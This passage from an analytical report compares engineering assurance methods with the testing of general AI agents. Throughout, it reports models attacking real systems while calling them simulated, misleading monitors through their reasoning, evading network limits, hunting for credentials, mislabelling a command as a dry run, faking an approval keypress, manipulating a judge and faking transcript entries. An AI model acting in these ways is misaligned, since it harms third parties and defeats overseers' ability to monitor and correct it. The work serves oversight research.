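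All the invalid arguments the researchers observed favoured continuing the attack. Mythos 5's confidence also grew without good reason as it went on. A grader model classified what Mythos 5 had seen since the summary as evidence against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 replays, and as evidence for a connection in only one.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed its arguments. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described a question as private, and 13% of the time otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words showed signs that Mythos 5 represented the environment as real in 19% of the steps where it called the environment simulated in its reasoning. These tools can produce false explanations, so Anthropic treats the finding as weak evidence.

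Either way, the reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Training in simulations may contribute to the mistake. In only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model called its surroundings simulated while excusing reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. These cases were concentrated in computer tasks that sometimes had no working solution. Anthropic did not establish that this caused the incidents. But if a model learned to treat broken websites as signs of a simulation, it would find many such signs on the real internet.

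### What a known simulation can still reveal

AISI recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that models also say this in real use, and for bad reasons. They cite OpenAI's finding that a model appeared to think it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic from real use. An agent that does harm whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will therefore sometimes do harm in the real world.

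A critic could answer that the model in a test was right. A person who shoots people in a video game is not a danger to the public, and an agent that attacks an obviously fake server may be equally harmless. AISI's argument holds only if the agent will also make the mistake outside the test. The rate of harm from such mistakes is

b × a

where b is how often the agent wrongly takes a real situation for a simulation, and a is how often it then does harm. A simulated test can help to estimate a but says little about b. Suppose that a is 30%. If b is 0.76%, the agent does harm in about 1 in 440 real situations that offer a similar temptation. If b is 75%, as in the replays of the internal model's deliberation, it does so in more than one in five.

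The low figure comes from ordinary company work and the high one from a hacking exercise that had gone wrong, so an agent could be fairly safe in one setting and very dangerous in the other. The bad behaviour is worth taking seriously in both settings, but neither figure can be read directly as the rate in real use.

Testers can learn more by examining why the model thought its surroundings were fake. If it noticed a mathematically impossible certificate, it had a clue that the real internet would not contain, so the test may be weak evidence of how it would behave there. If it pointed to the year or to a programmer's use of AI tools, the same reasoning would lead it to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Bad behaviour based on the second kind of reasoning should count almost as heavily as if the model had believed its target was real.

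Under the recommendation, testers would discount a model's restraint if it suspected a test, but would still count its attacks if it suspected a simulation. This is sensible for deciding how strongly to contain a model, because wrongly trusting it could injure people, while wrongly doubting it mostly wastes time and money. It would be unfair for ranking companies' models, since a model that is good at spotting simulations could look worse than an equally dangerous model that is bad at spotting them.

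## Which methods carry over to general agents

Researchers could rerun the attacks of 2026 from an earlier point with different evidence, which nobody can do with a real car crash. In most other ways, general agents are harder to test than cars, surgical robots or drones. Engineers developed their testing methods for machines that don't recognise a test and can't break out of it, so these methods may fail for agents that can do both.

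### Failure-free hours

A long record without failures puts a low upper limit on the failure rate if the trials are independent and the system doesn't change. A drone company can come close to meeting both conditions by flying one design for thousands of hours in varied weather.

General agents can build up a record far faster. A service that handles a billion turns a day would take 43 minutes to collect 30 million clean turns, enough to put the failure rate below about one in ten million if the turns were independent. But copies of a model share its faults, so if one copy mishandles a situation, the others probably will too. Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent trials the data is worth. If testers run each task m times, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, then n runs are worth roughly

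n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose testers run 100 tasks 100 times each and see no failures. If all 10,000 runs were independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. If the correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) is 0.5, the runs are equivalent to about 198 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1.5%.

Agents that communicate are even less independent. In AISI's July test, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A tester could count that as 700 failures or as one. Testers can isolate the agents, but the test then leaves out anything they would do together in real use.

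Counting failures also requires noticing them. A crashed drone is hard to miss, but Anthropic missed all four of its incidents until staff reviewed the company's past records. If monitoring catches a fraction d of failures, n independent trials with no detected failures give an upper limit of about 3/(nd) on the true failure rate. A monitor that catches one failure in 100 therefore makes this limit 100 times higher than a monitor that catches them all.

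Models also change every few months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November. Developers can save some testing by comparing a new model with an older one, as Zhao and colleagues proposed for cars, but any such comparison carries over whatever testers missed in the older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, argues that the model has no new worrying tendencies and is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. The next day, AISI began the test in which Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, deceived a real software maintainer.

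### Simulation

A car's software responds to a simulated pedestrian as it would to a real one if the sensor signals match, but a general agent may respond differently if it suspects a test. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. The company considered this rate low enough for the tests to remain informative.

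Testers could look only at the 71% of transcripts in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested, but the situations that make a model suspicious may also be the most dangerous. Anthropic also ran a version of its audit in which it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. This addresses the problem more directly, although the altered model may differ in other ways from the one people will use.

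Digital settings have an advantage that partly makes up for this. Testers can save the exact state of a simulated company, restart the agent from it a thousand times, and change one detail each time. This can make rare disasters much cheaper to study. Suppose that an agent deletes a customer's backups only after it finds a stray password and logs in with it. If it finds the password in 1% of runs, logs in 1% of the time after finding it, and deletes the backups 1% of the time after logging in, the chance of the disaster is

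p = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

Measuring that rate to within about 17% by plain simulation would take about 33 million runs. Testers could instead get a similar error with 30,000 runs. They would run the first step 10,000 times and save the state of the hundred or so runs in which the agent finds the password. They would restart from those saved states 10,000 times in total, then do the same for the last step. Each step yields about 100 successes, which gives an error of about 10%, and the three errors combine to about 17% if the restarts are close to independent.

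Statisticians call this method splitting. It works only for disasters whose steps testers can list in advance, and it estimates the disaster rate in simulation, which may differ from the rate in real use. AISI has measured something like the final step by checking whether models continue a sabotage attempt that is already under way.

### Proxies

A pig's gallbladder is a useful stand-in for a human one because surgeons know how the two are alike and how they differ. Similarly, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that many drugs strain the liver, so drug researchers know to look for liver damage and have established ways to measure it. The list of things that could go wrong with a drug is usually manageable in practice, though it is infinite in theory.

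Nobody has such a list for general agents. The link between test results and real-world behaviour is firmest for capabilities, since an agent that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network can probably break into similar real ones. Signs of a bad propensity are harder to interpret. AISI knew before its incident that models cheated in its cyber tests, but it had no way to estimate from the rate of cheating how often they would attack strangers.

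Companies also use proxies to predict what later models will be able to do. They test for weaker forms of a dangerous skill, on the assumption that these will appear well before the skill itself. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that a single advance may produce the weaker forms and the full skill at once. In either case, the dangerous skill could appear between two rounds of tests without warning.

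After a model is released, testers can measure how well a proxy predicted its real behaviour, as OpenAI did when it compared its replay forecasts with real conversations. But each new model provides only one comparison for each behaviour, and disasters are too rare for this method.

### A limited operating domain

A drone's battery limits how far it can fly, however capable its software is, but the barriers around a general agent are mostly software, and a more capable agent is better at finding flaws in them. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It used the access only to take shortcuts in its tasks.

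Other digital limits hold however clever the agent is. An agent can't use a password that doesn't exist or send data over a disconnected cable. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving each tool only the permissions and login details it needs and running it in a sandbox. This is the closest equivalent to flying in empty airspace, but developers have to apply it to everything within the agent's reach. For example, when Mythos Preview lacked login details for a service, it sometimes searched the available systems for them.

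SORA rates a drone by its highest possible speed, not its planned speed, and this rule carries over well to general agents. A company could rate an agent by everything its login details allow it to do, not just by the task it has been given. If an agent's job is to summarise invoices but its account can also pay them, the company would classify it as an agent that can move money.

Tight limits make an agent less useful. An agent that negotiates with suppliers has to write to people outside the company, and no boundary can block every dishonest message without also blocking some honest ones.

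### Run-time assurance

A drone's monitor compares height and speed with fixed limits. Engineers can restrict some of a general agent's actions with similar rules, such as no payment above $500, no deletion without a recent backup, or no message to an outside address. Simple software can enforce these rules without working out what the agent is trying to do.

Deception has no such definition. Whether a statement deceives someone depends on the truth, on what the agent knows and on what the reader will conclude. Simple rules can still stop some deceptive acts. During internal use, Anthropic told an early version of Mythos Preview to take only actions that changed nothing. The model tried to post a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, using a command that would also print a note falsely describing the command as a dry run. A monitor that relied on the note could have approved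 the command, while a rule against posting would have stopped it. The command didn't go through, and the model then called the attempt an accident.

Developers use a second AI model to monitor behaviour that no rule can define, but the agent may be able to fool it. Anthropic found that an early version of Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor flagging them. In fewer than ten cases, an earlier version tried to manipulate an AI judge that kept rejecting its work. Testers can measure how often such a monitor fails, but they can't prove that it will always work.

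Run-time assurance also needs a safe backup action. A drone can hover, and an agent can usually stop. Qi and colleagues' safeguards include rollback, which undoes an agent's changes. Some actions, such as leaking a secret, can't be undone, so the monitor has to check them before they happen.

### A human fallback

A surgeon can often pause a robot to think, while a safety driver may have only a second to react. Developers of a general agent can choose how much time people get, because software can hold an action until someone approves it, but the number of actions makes this difficult. According to The Decoder, the attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds. At 30 seconds per action, one person would have needed about six days without a break to review them.

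People who approve thousands of harmless actions will also stop reading them carefully, as the safety driver in Tempe stopped watching the road. It makes more sense to require approval only for the few actions that nobody could undo.

The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. In a case Anthropic describes, a tool blocked an early version of Mythos Preview from turning off permission checks. The model started a second agent with the checks on, then wrote a script that simulated the keypress that approves a command.

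### Gradual exposure before release

Robotaxi companies start on a few streets, and surgical teams start with a few patients. Starting small protects people if the first stage limits the possible harm and reveals problems that would also appear in the next. AI companies also usually expand access in stages, from their own staff to selected customers and then to the public.

The first stage is not fully contained, because staff may let an agent work on the company's own code and computers, including those used to train and monitor later models. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour delay before staff could use the model in agentic tools. During the delay, a small group ran about a dozen sets of tests, one of which replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

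The tests missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Anthropic says this was because its automated auditor struggled to simulate very long tasks, many of the worst behaviours were rare, and a small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of ordinary work. It adds that the short deadline encouraged testers to focus on blatant failures. Internal use was therefore part of the test, and it exposed the company's own systems to these behaviours.

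For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR looked at this stage at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing, and plausibly had a reason to. But METR thought that sustaining one against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it had observed.

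For the risk report, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows that they did not all come from internal use:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Public documents, mostly describing real use | 24 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

In 25 of the incidents, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

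The 44 incidents don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks they came from. They don't give a fair ranking of companies either, because Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which may reflect fuller disclosure rather than worse agents. METR's assessment covered February and March, before the summer's attacks. By July, some of OpenAI's agents were experimenting with faking entries in their own transcripts, so METR's finding about evidence is less reassuring now.

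### Restricted access and general release

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. A small pilot with outside partners had produced no reports of serious misbehaviour by the model, but a small pilot is unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. Anthropic's internal monitoring had found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than one in 500,000 outputs from earlier versions of the model, and no clear case in the final version. If a released model behaved dishonestly once in 500,000 outputs, a pilot would need about 1.5 million outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

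Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public less than three months after the restricted release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which did not have the hacking restrictions.

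The classifiers work like an operating domain, limiting the subjects the model can be used for. They mainly guard against deliberate misuse and do less to prevent harm that the agent causes on its own initiative during an ordinary task. The staged release did not show how Mythos 5 would treat strangers in AISI's hacking exercise, which began nearly seven weeks after the public first got access to the same underlying model.

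A company can at least withdraw a model quickly if it runs on the company's own servers, which isn't possible once users have downloaded it. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that would make the safeguards useless. Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US government directive that followed the discovery of a jailbreak technique. Both were back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

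Anthropic has kept the two versions. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, while Fable is open to everyone (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff at the two companies have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since nearly all the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* adds that someone could steal a dangerous model that its developer chose not to release, and argues that regulation should start before development.

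*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that outsiders know little about how companies decide to start using models internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) want companies to disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, either publicly or in private reports to regulators.

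*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends that medical agents go through silent testing, in which an agent works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. Before internal use, a company could test a general agent the same way by letting it receive real requests and propose actions that the software records but doesn't carry out. The test would become less realistic after the first proposed action, because nothing would respond to that action.

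### Arguments over safety engineering

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power list the hazards of a system and decide how much risk they will accept before judging whether it is safe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers should adapt these methods and that few have tried, even though engineers already use them on highly complex systems.

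Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reports that the case had no structured record of hazards, no argument that its list of threats was complete, and no target for acceptable risk, without which nobody can tell how strong the evidence needs to be.

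Critics can reply that these methods assume a kind of design AI models don't have. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers build an aircraft's controls to a precise specification and can divide a claim about the whole system into claims about its parts. Developers train a model instead, and can't trace its behaviour to parts they specified.

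Hazard analysis is useful for limiting what a general agent can damage, because engineers design everything surrounding the model. They can specify the agent's permissions and backups exactly, and work out what would happen if it misused each of its passwords, without predicting whether it will. The proofs for a drone's monitor rely on the same idea. Hazard analysis is much less useful for establishing that the agent is honest.

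*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. It recommends simpler systems for many safety-critical jobs. Developers can reply that people want general agents for work that nobody can specify in advance. That defence is reasonable for office work or research, but weak for controlling insulin doses, which a narrow program can already do.

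### Arguments over drug trials

Drug regulators require testing and can refuse approval. In 2026, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering a rule that advanced AI must be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to drug approval. The White House later appeared to soften its position, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026).

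The main argument for such a rule concerns incentives. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies test more because the regulator sets a higher bar than they would set themselves. The companies also have reason to behave well, since their future profits depend on getting new drugs approved. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval regulation for the most advanced AI, but sets out groundwork that should be done first.

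Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug regulation would work. A drug stays the same after approval, but an agent changes whenever its developer updates the model or adds a tool. Regulators also can't assign probabilities to harms that nobody has thought of. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* adds that drug regulators have a comparatively straightforward task because they can judge whether a product works by using an agreed end point.

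A regulator could avoid part of this problem by approving a complete system for a stated use. *Agentic AI in medicine* recommends that trial reports specify the agent's version, tools, permissions and human oversight. The FDA had approved over 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. But approving each use separately would poorly suit an agent that people buy because it can do almost anything.

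Others object to the delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that the FDA caused thousands of deaths a year by approving heart drugs called beta blockers later than Europe did. This is a serious objection to delaying a useful product for long. But a drug's side effects mostly harm patients who hope to benefit from it, while an agent can harm people who never chose to use it, like the maintainer in AISI's test. Regulators could also limit the delay by requiring approval only for agents with dangerous permissions.

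The most useful part of drug regulation may be its control over early exposure. A company needs permission before it first gives people in the United States an experimental drug, whereas AI companies largely decide for themselves when an agent may start work on their internal systems. The FDA also sees trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside AI testers typically get days rather than weeks to work with a model. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

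### The methods compared

| Method | Condition | Does it hold for general agents? | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free hours | Independent, visible failures in a stable system | Mostly not | Count separate tasks and causes instead of runs, and retest each version |
| Simulation | The agent behaves as it would in real use | Often not, but testers can reset and branch the setting | Compare with real records and check for evaluation awareness |
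| Proxies | A known link between stand-in and target | Partly for capabilities, rarely for propensities | Compare test results with real behaviour after each release |
| Limited operating domain | A boundary the agent can't cross | Only where the agent has no connection or login details to exploit | Remove unneeded access and try to break the boundary before use |
| Run-time assurance | A checkable definition of unsafe | For payments or deletions, but not for deception | Set fixed rules for irreversible actions and use AI monitors for the rest |
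| Human fallback | Time to act | Yes, if software holds the action | Hold only irreversible actions, and keep the agent from approving them |
| Gradual exposure | Early stages that limit harm and reveal later problems | Partly, because internal use can already be dangerous | Test before internal use, monitor it and let outsiders review it |
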